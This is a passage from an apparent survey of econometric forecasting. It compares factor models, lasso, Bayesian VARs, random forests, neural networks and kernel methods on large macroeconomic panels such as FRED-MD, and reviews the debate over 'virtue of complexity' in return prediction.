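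A split on an irrelevant predictor also makes later splits less effective, because the tree must repeat its useful splits in both halves of the data. For a tree with eight final groups and one useful predictor with a linear effect, their formula implies that the tree misses 1/64 of the signal's variance if all seven splits use that predictor, and 1/16 if the first split falls on an irrelevant one. The calculation ignores estimation error, which would add to the loss because each half has fewer months.

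Borup and colleagues apply Bai and Ng's remedy for factor models to forests. They select predictors with lasso, then fit the forest to those. But trees built from the same few predictors make similar mistakes. With many trees, the forest's squared error is roughly that of a single tree multiplied by the correlation between the errors of two trees, so more accurate trees help only if this correlation doesn't rise too much.

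The test used 100 FRED-MD series from 1970 to 2018. Forecasts started in 1985, and trees were at most three splits deep. The table gives the mean squared error of the forest with preselected predictors, divided by that of a forest with all 100 series.

| Predictors kept | Employment, 1 month | Employment, 12 months | Industrial production, 1 month | Industrial production, 12 months | Change in inflation, 1 month | Change in inflation, 12 months |
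|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.031 | 0.909 | 1.095 | 0.872 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.878 | 1.009 | 0.927 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.920 | 1.021 | 0.875 | 1.006 | 0.993 |
| 30 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 1.012 | 0.898 | 1.005 | 0.988 |
| 50 | 1.025 | 0.926 | 1.013 | 0.889 | 1.010 | 0.988 |

Preselection clearly helped at twelve months for the two activity variables and made little difference at one month. The largest gains cut squared error by 12–13%, or root mean squared error by 6–7%. For inflation the gains came mostly at three months, where keeping five predictors gave a ratio of 0.906. Across the three horizons, 10 of the 45 macroeconomic comparisons were significant at the 10% level, compared with the four or five expected by chance. Eight of the ten were for activity at twelve months.

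Borup and colleagues attribute the long-horizon gains to weaker signals, which fits their theory. They recommend keeping 10–30% of the predictors, but they chose this range after seeing the results, which a forecaster in 1985 could not have done. In the version published in 2023, they recommend 5–30% and report gains of up to 21%.

Lasso could discard a predictor that matters only through its square or cube, so they also ran the selection with squares and cubes included. The conclusions stayed the same, and the results at one month improved a little.

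### Why the form of the inputs matters

Rotating the factors does not change a diffusion-index forecast, and the same holds for the inputs of any ordinary regression with fewer inputs than months. For example, a regression on a short and a long interest rate gives the same forecast as one on the long rate and the spread between them.

A penalty breaks this equivalence. Suppose the target moves one for one with the spread. The coefficients are 1 and −1 if the inputs are the two rates, and 0 and 1 if they are the long rate and the spread. The penalty is $2\lambda$ in the first case and $\lambda$ in the second, for both ridge and lasso. Both methods therefore shrink the true relationship more when the inputs are the two rates, and lasso also has to keep two predictors instead of one.

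Trees are also sensitive to the form of their inputs because they split on one input at a time. A single split can separate months with a negative spread from the rest if the spread is an input. With only the two rates as inputs, the boundary is diagonal, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of splits, each of which leaves fewer months for the next. Similarly, growth over the past year is the sum of twelve monthly growth rates, and a tree that has only the monthly rates needs many splits to imitate one threshold on the sum. But taking the logarithm of a positive input hardly affects a tree, because the months stay in the same order.

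A pure rotation of the predictors preserves all distances between months, so ridge regression and a Gaussian kernel give the same forecast before and after it. Replacing a standardised panel with all of its principal components is such a rotation, provided the forecaster doesn't rescale the components. Forecasts from lasso and forests do change, because these methods treat each input separately.

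Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this in a test that applies ridge, lasso and a mixture of the two to the raw panel, to all of its principal components, and to the components of a panel that also includes the lags. None of the three versions drops any component in advance, so the comparison shows whether a few components can contain a signal that no small group of series contains. Later experiments measured how much moving averages and other transformations help nonlinear learners.

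### Neural networks with factors as inputs

Nonparametric regression, which estimates a function without assuming its form, can need far more data when there are many inputs. If the function has $N$ inputs and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), the squared error of the best possible method falls with the number of observations $T$ at the rate $T^{-2\beta/(2\beta+N)}$. With a smoothness of 2, halving the squared error takes about five times as much data for five inputs and about 12 billion times as much for 130.

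In *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*, Fan and Gu (2022) avoid the first case by assuming that the target depends only on a few factors and the idiosyncratic parts of a few series. They propose two networks. The simpler one takes only estimated factors as inputs. These are weighted sums of the panel, with weights that come from a principal components analysis of separate data and stay fixed during training. The fuller one also takes a few weighted sums of the individual series, with a penalty that pushes most of these weights towards zero.

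They prove that the squared error of the fuller network is, up to constants, at most

$$\left(\frac{\ln T}{T}\right)^{\frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma+1}} + \frac{\ln N}{T} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The first term is the error from learning the function, where $\gamma$ is the smoothness divided by the number of inputs for the hardest piece of the function. A function that is a sum of one-input pieces is therefore much easier to learn than one in which all the inputs interact. The second term is the error from finding the relevant series, and the third is the error from estimating the factors. Fan and Gu also show that no method has a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic terms.

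With 700 months, 126 series, five interacting factors and a smoothness of 2, the three terms are 0.125, 0.007 and 0.008. The constants are unknown, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but learning the shape of the relationship appears to add far more error than searching the panel. The proof also assumes independent observations, which monthly economic data are not, and training that comes close to the best possible fit.

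In the first set of simulations, the target depended on five factors through curves such as cosines and square roots. Fan and Gu trained on 500 observations with panels of 100 to 4,000 series and compared several sets of inputs:

- **Estimated factors:** accuracy improved as the panel grew, and with 1,000 series it almost matched that of a network with the true factors.
- **Raw panel:** the network did badly at every panel size.
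- **Factors and raw panel together, without selection:** the results were almost the same as for the raw panel alone.
- **Factor weights trained together with the network:** the loss was small for small panels and grew with the number of series.

Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training to reduce overfitting, helped the raw-panel network a lot, but the network's error still rose as the number of series grew beyond 1,000. Eight observations were enough to estimate the factor weights.

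This design favoured factors because the individual series contained no other useful information. In a second set of simulations, where the target also depended on the idiosyncratic parts of five series, the fuller network clearly beat the one with factors alone. In one run with a nonlinear target and 1,000 series, it found three of the five and missed the other two, which had weak signals.

Fan and Gu also applied the fuller network to FRED-MD, but the models predicted each series from the other series in the same month rather than forecasting it. The network's R-squared was 0.88 for the number of people unemployed for 15–26 weeks, against 0.77 for the best linear method and 0.06 for a regression on factors alone. For two short-term interest rate spreads, it was 0.89 and 0.93, against 0.81 and 0.90 for the best linear methods. FRED-MD also contains the numbers unemployed for at least 15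 weeks and for at least 27 weeks. Before the series are converted to growth rates, the difference between these two is exactly the first target. The results show that factors can lose information about a single series, but they have little bearing on how well networks forecast.

### Many parameters from few predictors

A model can have many parameters but few predictors. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that very large models forecast stock returns better than small ones, but their large models use only 15 predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio and last month's return. They create up to 12,000 inputs by taking random weighted sums of these predictors and computing the sine and cosine of each sum. They then regress the monthly US market return on all the inputs, in the most extreme case using only the past 12 months of data and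 no explicit penalty.

The expected error of least squares, by the formula given earlier, becomes infinite as the number of inputs $P$ approaches the number of months $T$. Past that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set whose squares have the smallest sum. Belkin and colleagues showed that, for independent Gaussian inputs, the penalty for estimation is then $T/(P-T-1)$ as a share of the noise variance. With 12 months, it is 600% for 15 inputs and 0.1% for 12,000. But the larger model shrinks its forecasts almost to zero. That doesn't matter for an investor who sizes positions in proportion to the forecast and judges the result by the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, because the scale of the forecasts cancels out.

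Kelly and colleagues prove that simple models understate how predictable returns are. In their theory, accuracy and the Sharpe ratio generally rise with the number of parameters. They report the same pattern in US data and attribute the gains largely to predicting recessions. In slides published by EDHEC (2025), Kelly compares this pattern with image and language models, which can fit their training data exactly and still predict best.

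By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to Brown (2025), *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. The most direct challenge on what such a model learns is Nagel (2025), *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. With thousands of random inputs, the regression is almost the same as kernel ridge regression with no penalty, so its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. Months whose predictors are closer to the current ones get more weight. Most predictors change slowly, so these are nearly always the most recent months. The forecast is therefore high when recent returns were high, and trading on it is a momentum strategy. In turbulent times the predictors are more volatile, so all past months are less similar to the current one and the positions shrink.

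Nagel built a simple strategy with these two features and no estimated parameters. Its information ratio (the return not explained by the market, divided by the volatility of that return) was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 inputs. Controlling for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the complex model's abnormal return and reduced its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9.

Nagel also altered the data. When he added a component to past returns so that they tended to reverse, the complex model still bet on momentum and lost money. When he scrambled the predictors, destroying most of their information but keeping their persistence and volatility, the model earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before. These tests are strong evidence that the model did not learn its strategy from the 12 months of data. He finds the same mechanism with windows of 60 and 120 months.

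Other critics went after the measurement and the limits of learning:

- Jonathan Berk objected that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws of the inputs, which no investor could have earned.
- Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of complexity disappears if the forecasts are averaged over the draws before computing performance. He also questioned the lack of an intercept in the regression.
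- Hasan Fallahgoul derived bounds under which samples of this size are too small to learn complex relationships at all.

Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models effectively produces a large one, so Buncic's comparison is no longer between simple and complex models. They left out the intercept, according to the summary in Seoul National University's *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), to keep the model from picking up the well-known momentum effect. This defence is hard to reconcile with Nagel's finding that the model follows momentum anyway. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud argue that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or evidence. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and stress the limits to learning in small samples. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) examines those limits, using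 up to 20,000 random inputs to estimate a lower bound on how predictable a variable truly is, as opposed to how well a model forecasts it.

Nagel's criticism applies less strongly to macroeconomic forecasts from long samples. He notes that with decades of data, the same method can sensibly find past months that resemble the present and average what followed. Kernel ridge regression can do this with 700 months of data but not with 12. But he warns that even several decades may be short relative to the number of possible nonlinear patterns. US data from 1960 to 2017 contain only eight recessions from which to learn how the economy behaves differently in a slump.

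## Contests between linear methods since 2002

A nonlinear learner is worth using only if it forecasts better than a good linear method given the same data. Economists have compared linear methods on large panels for more than twenty years. Their results show how much the extra series improved forecasts, and for which targets, before they added machine learning to the comparisons.

### Activity and prices in the first large test

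Stock and Watson set the pattern for later contests in the 2002 paper that applied the diffusion-index forecast to 215 monthly series. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, with simulated forecast dates from 1970 to 1998. They compared the diffusion-index forecast with an autoregression, a three-variable system and a regression on hand-picked leading indicators. The table gives mean squared errors twelve months ahead, relative to the autoregression.

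| Target | Leading indicators | Three-variable system | Factors, number chosen by BIC | Fixed number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
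| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The forecasts in the last column use two factors for the activity measures and one for the price indexes. The gains correspond to a relative RMSFE of 0.69 for sales and 0.76 for industrial production.

Different inputs helped forecast activity and prices. For all four activity measures, one factor alone gave little or no improvement, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.06, and adding the second produced most of the gain, as it did for industrial production in the 149-series test. The first factor mainly reflects output and employment, and the second reflects interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. With these factors in the equation, the target's own lags added almost nothing.

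The lags were essential for forecasting prices, and without them the ratios rose to between 1.30 and 2.40. One factor was usually enough. Adding more made the twelve-month forecasts of consumer prices worse, with a ratio of 0.64 for one factor and 0.76 for three. In a related study, Stock and Watson computed the single factor from real activity series alone, which lowered squared errors by roughly another 10%.

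The ranking also depended on the forecast horizon. Six months ahead, the leading indicators matched the factors for industrial production and beat them for employment. At 24 months they did worse than the autoregression for all four activity measures, while the factor forecasts had ratios between 0.57 and 0.82. Stock and Watson chose the indicators partly for their past forecasting success, so the indicator forecasts probably look better than they would have in real use.

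The biggest gains are also the least certain. The ratio of 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so it is only 1.6 standard errors below 1. The ratio of 0.72 for consumer prices has a standard error of 0.14, which puts it two standard errors below 1. The 28-year test period includes only a handful of recessions, when output forecasts differ most.

### How many series are enough

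Stock and Watson compared a very large panel with very small models, so their results don't show whether twenty well-chosen series would have done as well. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) tested this in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions* by enlarging one model step by step.

A vector autoregression predicts every variable in a system from the recent values of all of them. With 131 variables and 13 monthly lags, each equation has 1,704 coefficients, and Bańbura and colleagues estimated them from only ten years of data at a time. Least squares cannot estimate that many coefficients from so few observations, but a Bayesian version can because it combines the data with a prior guess about the coefficients. The prior guess is that each trending variable follows a random walk with drift, which on its own would forecast the variable's latest value plus its average growth. A setting $\lambda$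 controls how far the data can move the estimates from this guess, from not at all when $\lambda$ is zero to the least-squares result when it is infinite.

The prior must be tighter in larger systems, for the same reason that a ridge penalty must grow with the panel. Bańbura and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that every model fitted the data of the 1960s equally well. This gave a $\lambda$ of 0.262 for seven variables, 0.108 for twenty and 0.035 for 131. The smallest model, with only employment, consumer prices and the Federal Reserve's policy rate, had no shrinkage.

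The table gives their mean squared errors relative to a random walk with drift, for forecasts covering 1971 to 2003. The errors are for the version with an additional prior, which pulls the system towards a model in growth rates and improved the larger models.

| Target and horizon | 3 variables | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 3 months | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
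| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Policy rate, 3 months | 1.77 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Policy rate, 12 months | 2.59 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Adding the last 111 series to about twenty aggregate variables lowered squared errors by at most 7% for prices and the policy rate, but by 17% to 27% for employment, depending on the horizon. Bańbura and colleagues concluded that forecasters need no more than about twenty aggregates, which fits the results for prices and the policy rate but not for employment. Employment forecasts may have kept improving because the large panel contains sectoral data that the twenty aggregates leave out.

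The step from three variables to twenty exaggerates the value of extra data, however, because the three-variable model is a weak benchmark that estimates 40 coefficients per equation from ten years of data. When Bańbura and colleagues used the BIC to select fewer lags, the same three variables forecast much better. One month ahead, the ratio for consumer prices fell from 0.89 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the 131-variable model without the additional prior, so most of the panel's apparent gain was available from three variables. For employment the ratio fell from 1.14 to 0.73, but the 131-variable model was still much better at 0.46.

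The same experiment shows how inaccurate forecasts can be without shrinkage. Least squares on the seven-variable system with 13 lags produced squared errors for employment 7.6 times those of the random walk one month ahead and 22 times twelve months ahead.

Bańbura and colleagues also tried a small system augmented with one or three factors from the panel. With three factors and a lag length chosen by BIC, it was slightly less accurate than the large Bayesian model in most comparisons. It was more accurate for the policy rate twelve months ahead, with a relative error of 1.46 against 1.93, though both models forecast worse than the random walk. The additional prior later removed this weakness of the large model.

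### Smaller gains in later tests

The early results encouraged central banks to adopt factor models, and dozens of studies repeated the exercise with other countries, periods and panels. *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (Eickmeier and Ziegler, 2006) is a meta-analysis of 45,111 relative RMSFEs from 46 such studies. Excluding outliers, the average was about 0.98 for inflation and just under 0.99 for output.

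An average gain of one or two percent is much smaller than the gains Stock and Watson reported, partly because Eickmeier and Ziegler's average includes comparisons with ridge regression, forecast averages and other methods that also use the whole panel. Factor models did slightly worse than those methods but generally better than small models. For inflation, however, they did worse on average than simple univariate models and about as well as small vector autoregressions.

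Eickmeier and Ziegler then regressed the relative errors on features of each test. Larger panels were associated with better factor forecasts. Selecting series before computing the factors did not help, and for inflation it was associated with worse results. For output, the gains from factor models were smaller at longer horizons, the opposite of the pattern in Stock and Watson's tests.

The choice of estimation window mattered more than any of this. Relative errors were 10 percentage points lower for output and 16 lower for inflation when researchers estimated their models on a moving window of recent data instead of all the data up to the forecast date. Eickmeier and Ziegler interpret this as a sign that economic relationships change over time, so old data make forecasts worse. But the studies being compared differ in many other ways, and Bańbura and colleagues found that switching between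 the two schemes did not change their conclusions.

The huge number of results also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each study contributed nearly a thousand on average from the same data and the same recessions. The published version, *How successful are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?* (Eickmeier and Ziegler, 2008), again found that factor models tend to beat small models and do slightly worse than pooled forecasts.

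A second reason for shrinking gains is that the economy became harder to predict. *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico, 2005) applied three statistical methods to 131 monthly US series and compared the forecasts with naive ones before and after the mid-1980s. The advantage over the naive forecasts fell sharply for several measures of inflation and activity. It also shrank for forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and professional forecasters, so the cause cannot be specific to factor models.

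Output and inflation fluctuated much less after the mid-1980s. In a calm period, a forecast's error relative to that of a naive forecast can rise even when the forecast becomes more accurate. Suppose a naive forecast has a squared error of 10, half of it predictable from the panel. A forecast that uses the panel perfectly then has an error of 5 and a relative error of 0.50. If the predictable part falls to 1 and the unpredictable part to 3, the lowest possible error falls to 3, but the relative error rises to 0.75.

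A later version of *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* links the loss of predictability to particular predictors. Inflation became harder to predict as real activity, especially housing, lost its predictive power. Activity became harder to predict as the term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates, stopped being informative. Stock and Watson's second factor reflects interest rate spreads, and their test period starts in 1970, so much of their average gain probably comes from the turbulent first half of that period.

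### Different winners for different targets

Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, ran a larger contest on more recent data. They used 134 series from the FRED-MD panel, made 540 monthly forecasts from 1970 to 2014 for each of seven horizons, and estimated every model on about ten years of data. The methods included univariate models, many kinds of factor model and averages of all the forecasts.

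Complete subset regression, one of their most successful methods, regresses the target on a small random subset of the panel, for example 20 series, repeats this for up to 20,000 subsets, and averages the forecasts. This averaging is another way of shrinking coefficients. If the predictors were uncorrelated, a series would get its ordinary least-squares coefficient in the 15% of regressions that include it and zero in the others, so its average coefficient would be 15% of the least-squares one.

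The table shows ratios of mean squared errors to those of an autoregression.

| Target and horizon | ARMA(1,1) | Diffusion index | Subset regression, 20 series | Average of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 3 months | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Employment, 3 months | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
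| Change in inflation, 3 months | 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| Change in inflation, 12 months | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| S&P 500 returns, 3 months | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| S&P 500 returns, 12 months | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

For industrial production and employment, nearly every method that used the panel beat the autoregression, by up to about 40% for industrial production. Averages did at least as well as the best single methods in most cases. Gains were larger in recessions at most horizons. For industrial production three months ahead, the best method in recessions had a ratio of 0.55, and the best in other periods had 0.77. Leroux and colleagues identified these methods after seeing the results, so a forecaster could not have been sure of achieving either ratio.

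The change in inflation went the other way. Up to eight months ahead, the best or nearly the best forecast came from a model with no other series in it, the ARMA(1,1):

$$y_{t+1} = \alpha + \rho y_t + \theta e_t + e_{t+1}.$$

An ARMA(1,1) model predicts next month's value from the latest value and the latest forecast error. Leroux and colleagues suggest that changes in inflation are largely unrelated to anything in the panel, so the larger models only add estimation error.

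The autoregressive benchmark may also be part of the problem. An ARMA(1,1) is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags, whose coefficients can shrink slowly. With $\rho = 0$ and $\theta = -0.8$, the first three are −0.8, −0.64 and −0.51, and the seventh is still −0.21. An autoregression has to estimate each coefficient it includes separately and omit the rest, whereas the ARMA model needs only $\theta$. A data-rich model that narrowly beats an autoregression for inflation may therefore still forecast less accurately than a better model of inflation's own past.

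These results don't necessarily contradict Stock and Watson's gains for prices, because the two teams forecast different things. Stock and Watson predicted average inflation over the coming year minus the current month's inflation. Leroux and colleagues predicted the change in monthly inflation between now and a single month a year ahead, a much noisier target. Leroux and colleagues also estimated their models on ten years of data, whereas Stock and Watson used all data from 1960 on.

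For stock returns, the simple average of all forecasts was best at short horizons, but its gain of 3–4% in squared error was not statistically significant. Eight months ahead, the squared error of subset regression relative to the benchmark rose from 0.98 with one predictor per regression to 1.45 with twenty, which showed how little signal there was. For industrial production three months ahead, the same change lowered the ratio from 0.97 to 0.72. For exchange rates, no data-rich model beat the autoregression in squared error.

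Leroux and colleagues also tested Bai and Ng's targeted predictors, using lasso to choose 30 series. For industrial production, selection improved the ratio from 0.80 to 0.73 at three months but worsened it from 0.65 to 0.85 at twelve. This fits Eickmeier and Ziegler's finding that selecting series first had not generally improved forecasts.

### Does the signal lie in a few series or in many?

The methods that did well in these contests, such as factors, ridge-like priors and averages, all spread their weight over many series. They suit a dense signal, where many predictors each matter a little, while lasso suits a sparse signal, where only a few matter. Lasso selects a short list of predictors in either case, so a short list from lasso alone is not evidence that the signal is sparse.

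In 2021, Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri published a test that does not assume in advance whether few or many predictors matter. They gave each coefficient a spike-and-slab prior. The coefficient is exactly zero with probability $1-q$ (the spike), and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2\gamma^2$ (the slab), where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The values of $q$ and $\gamma$ are unknown, and the data determine how plausible each value is. A small $q$ means a sparse model, while $q = 1$ includes every series and makes the model a ridge regression.

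Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri treated all values of $q$ as equally likely in advance, and did the same for the share of the target's variance that the predictors explain. For $k$ standardised predictors, this share is

$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2 + 1}.$$

The formula links the number of predictors to the size of their effects. If 130 uncorrelated series together explain 30% of the variance and all of them matter, a typical coefficient is 0.06 times the noise's standard deviation. If only five of them explain that 30%, it is 0.29 times. With 700 months of data, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.04 in the same units, so the five would be easy to detect, at nearly eight standard errors from zero.

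"Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity" applied the same model to six datasets. Two came from macroeconomics (US industrial production with the FRED-MD series, and growth across countries), two from finance (the equity premium, and returns across individual stocks) and two from microeconomics (crime rates in US states, and court rulings on the seizure of property). Only the crime data clearly favoured a small set of predictors. In the other five, the probability was spread over many models, a lot of them with many predictors, and it was often unclear which predictors belonged. The paper attributed the apparent sparsity of economic data to methods that impose it.

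Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied that this conclusion depends on the prior and could be mistaken. They ran three experiments on the model's robustness and found that the estimated degree of sparsity was sensitive to the distribution assumed for the non-zero coefficients.

The criticism has force because macroeconomic series overlap so much. If the other series explain 95% of the variance in one series, which is realistic for a national housing total and its regional parts, the standard error of its coefficient is about 4.5 times larger than if it were uncorrelated with them, or 0.17 with 700 months. A coefficient of 0.29 is then less than two standard errors from zero, and a sparse signal no longer looks very different from a dense one. With so little information in the data, the result depends on the prior. Fava and Lopes therefore weaken the case for density without making much of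 a case for sparsity.

The overlap also makes lasso's selections unstable. For example, suppose that two standardised series have a correlation of 0.95 and the target depends only on the first, with a coefficient of 0.2 times the noise's standard deviation. As its penalty is relaxed, lasso first selects the series with the larger sample covariance with the target. With 240 months of data, that will be the wrong series in about 31% of samples, or 41% if the correlation is 0.99.

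Mistakenly using the second series instead of the first raises the forecast's squared error by only 0.4% of the noise variance. Forecasters can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over sparsity, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer an economic explanation from the selected series.

### What single series add to the factors

A panel may contain both a few factors that drive every series and some links between particular series. Martin, Luati and colleagues (2025), in *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression*, tested this by forecasting in two stages. They first extracted the factors by principal components and forecast them. They then tried to forecast the part of each series that the factors don't explain, its idiosyncratic part, from last period's idiosyncratic parts of the other series.

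Two methods were compared for the second stage. One used lasso to select individual links between series. The other sorted the series into groups that move together and predicted each series by least squares from all members of its own group. Grouping is a compromise between sparse and dense methods, since it ignores most of the panel but doesn't try to choose between nearly identical series.

Lasso did not help even in simulated data that contained such links. With 100 series and a window of 1,000 observations, the mean squared error was 1.91 with factors alone, 1.95 with the lasso stage added and 1.87 with the grouping. The differences are small, but adding lasso increased the error despite far more data than monthly series provide.

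Results were more encouraging for daily stock returns. Martin and colleagues forecast the next day's returns of 648 assets from 2004 to 2020 and traded on the predicted signs. Before trading costs, the Sharpe ratio was 1.27 with factors alone, 1.64 with lasso and 1.95 with groups. Profits with lasso were steadier but smaller than with factors alone, averaging 2.36 hundredths of a percent per day compared with 3.09.

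Their test on FRED-MD is closer to the question here. They forecast the monthly growth of US industrial production one month ahead from 2000 to 2019, using 122 series, eight factors and a 40-year window. The mean squared error was 0.0077 both with factors alone and with the lasso stage. With groups it was 0.0074, a 2% improvement in RMSFE. They did not report a significance test, and with 240 forecasts the difference could easily be luck. For industrial production at this horizon, eight factors seem to have captured nearly everything a linear method could get from the other series.

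## Experiments that add predictors and nonlinearity separately

The comparisons described so far show which method forecast best, but rarely why. A random forest on a large panel differs from an autoregression in its inputs, the relationships it can fit, how it limits overfitting and how the forecaster chooses its settings, so any of these differences could explain why the forest wins.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

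Goulet Coulombe and colleagues start with two standard linear models, an autoregression for the data-poor case and a diffusion-index forecast for the data-rich case. To separate the effects of different machine-learning ingredients, they add them to these models alone or in combination.

| Ingredient | Standard version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the target's own lags | own lags plus a 134-series panel |
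| Shape of the relationship | linear | kernel ridge regression, random forest |
| Handling of the large panel | a few factors | ridge, lasso or a mixture of the two, on three versions of the panel |
| Choice of settings | Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | Akaike criterion, two kinds of cross-validation |
| Loss function in estimation | squared error | a loss that ignores small errors |

This gives 46 models, 14 data-poor and 32 data-rich. The targets are industrial production, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, housing starts, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury yield and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The horizons are 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. Each model forecasts all 25 combinations of target and horizon at 456 dates from 1980 to 2017, for a total of about 524,000 forecasts. The team re-estimated every model each month on all the data since 1960 and chose each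 model's settings again every two years.

To turn half a million errors into a few effects, they first gave each forecast its own R-squared:

$$R^2_{t,v,h,m} = 1 - \frac{e^2_{t,v,h,m}}{\text{variance of target } v \text{ at horizon } h}$$

Here $e$ is the error of model $m$ in month $t$. They then took groups of models that differ in a single ingredient and ran the regression

$$R^2_{t,v,h,m} = \alpha D_m + \psi_{t,v,h} + u_{t,v,h,m}.$$

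$D_m$ is 1 if the model has the ingredient and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha$ is the average gain from adding it. The fixed effect $\psi_{t,v,h}$ is a separate constant for each combination of month, target and horizon. It absorbs whatever made that outcome hard to forecast for all models, so the regression compares models only on the same month, target and horizon. With two models, one target and one horizon, testing whether $\alpha$ is zero amounts to the Diebold–Mariano test.

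The gain is measured in percentage points of the target's variance. If a linear model has an R-squared of 0.30 and an ingredient adds 10 points, the mean squared error falls from 70% to 60% of the variance. This cuts the mean squared error by 14% and the RMSFE by about 7%.

Large errors also dominate the average. Suppose the target's variance is 4. In a crisis month the linear model misses by 3 and the nonlinear one by 2.5, so the nonlinear model's R-squared for that month is higher by 0.6875. In a calm month the linear model misses by 0.5 and the nonlinear one by 0.6, so the linear model's R-squared is higher by 0.0275. It takes 25 such calm months to offset the crisis month.

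### What the panel and nonlinearity each add

The large panel improved accuracy on average, and its contribution grew with the horizon for most targets, but not for the yield gap or housing starts. For housing starts, the panel made forecasts significantly worse over the last 20 years of the test period.

Nonlinearity showed a similar pattern but had larger effects. It helped in almost all of the 25 cases, by up to 23 points of R-squared, though the typical gain was much smaller. A second regression in the same paper relates the gain to economic conditions, measured as deviations from their averages, so its constant is roughly the gain under average conditions. The table shows these constants and two figures calculated from them.

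| Models and horizons | Average gain from nonlinearity, points of R-squared |
|---|---|
| All models, all five horizons | 5.8 |
| All models, 9 to 24 months | 9.0 |
| All models, 1 and 3 months (implied) | about 1 |
| Data-rich models, 9 to 24 months | 13.5 |
| Data-poor models, 9 to 24 months (implied) | about 4.5 |

Nonlinearity helped very little at short horizons. At long horizons, it helped about three times as much with the panel as without it. If a linear factor model has an R-squared of 0.30, raising it by 13.5 points lowers the model's RMSFE by about 10%. The gains were larger when macroeconomic uncertainty was high. They did not depend on recessions and were, if anything, larger in expansions.

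In the data-rich case, the gains from kernel ridge regression and random forests were almost never statistically different from each other. This suggests that the gains came from nonlinearity, which both methods share, rather than from something specific to one algorithm. In the data-poor case, kernel ridge regression improved forecasts for all five targets, while random forests improved only two and made the others worse.

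Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried nine alternatives to factors, combining three penalties with three versions of the panel, and none did better than the factor model on average. Choosing a sparse method could lower R-squared by up to 20 points, which fits earlier evidence from comparisons of linear models that macroeconomic signals are spread over many series. The dense alternatives performed close to the factor model because ridge regression and factors are nearly equivalent.

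The choice of settings mattered far less. For the linear data-rich models, replacing the BIC with K-fold cross-validation, which split the past data into five parts and left out each in turn, lowered R-squared by an insignificant 0.3 points. Cross-validation that tested only on the most recent 25% of the past data lowered it by 1.4 points, with most of the loss in recessions. K-fold's better result is slightly surprising, because its theoretical justification requires forecast errors that are uncorrelated over time, and errors in forecasts of twelve-month growth are correlated because the forecast periods overlap. Perhaps it did better because settings chosen from the whole past change little when the economy turns.

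The alternative loss function generally made forecasts worse. When support vector regression, a popular nonlinear method that uses this loss, forecast well, the improvement came from its kernel rather than the loss.

The conclusions held when the team scored forecasts by absolute instead of squared error, and when it forecast quarterly US targets. They also held for monthly Canadian data, though nonlinearity helped less there. Feed-forward neural networks and boosted trees (which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it) led to similar conclusions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also report in the published abstract that nonlinearity helps density forecasts, which give probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of a single number.

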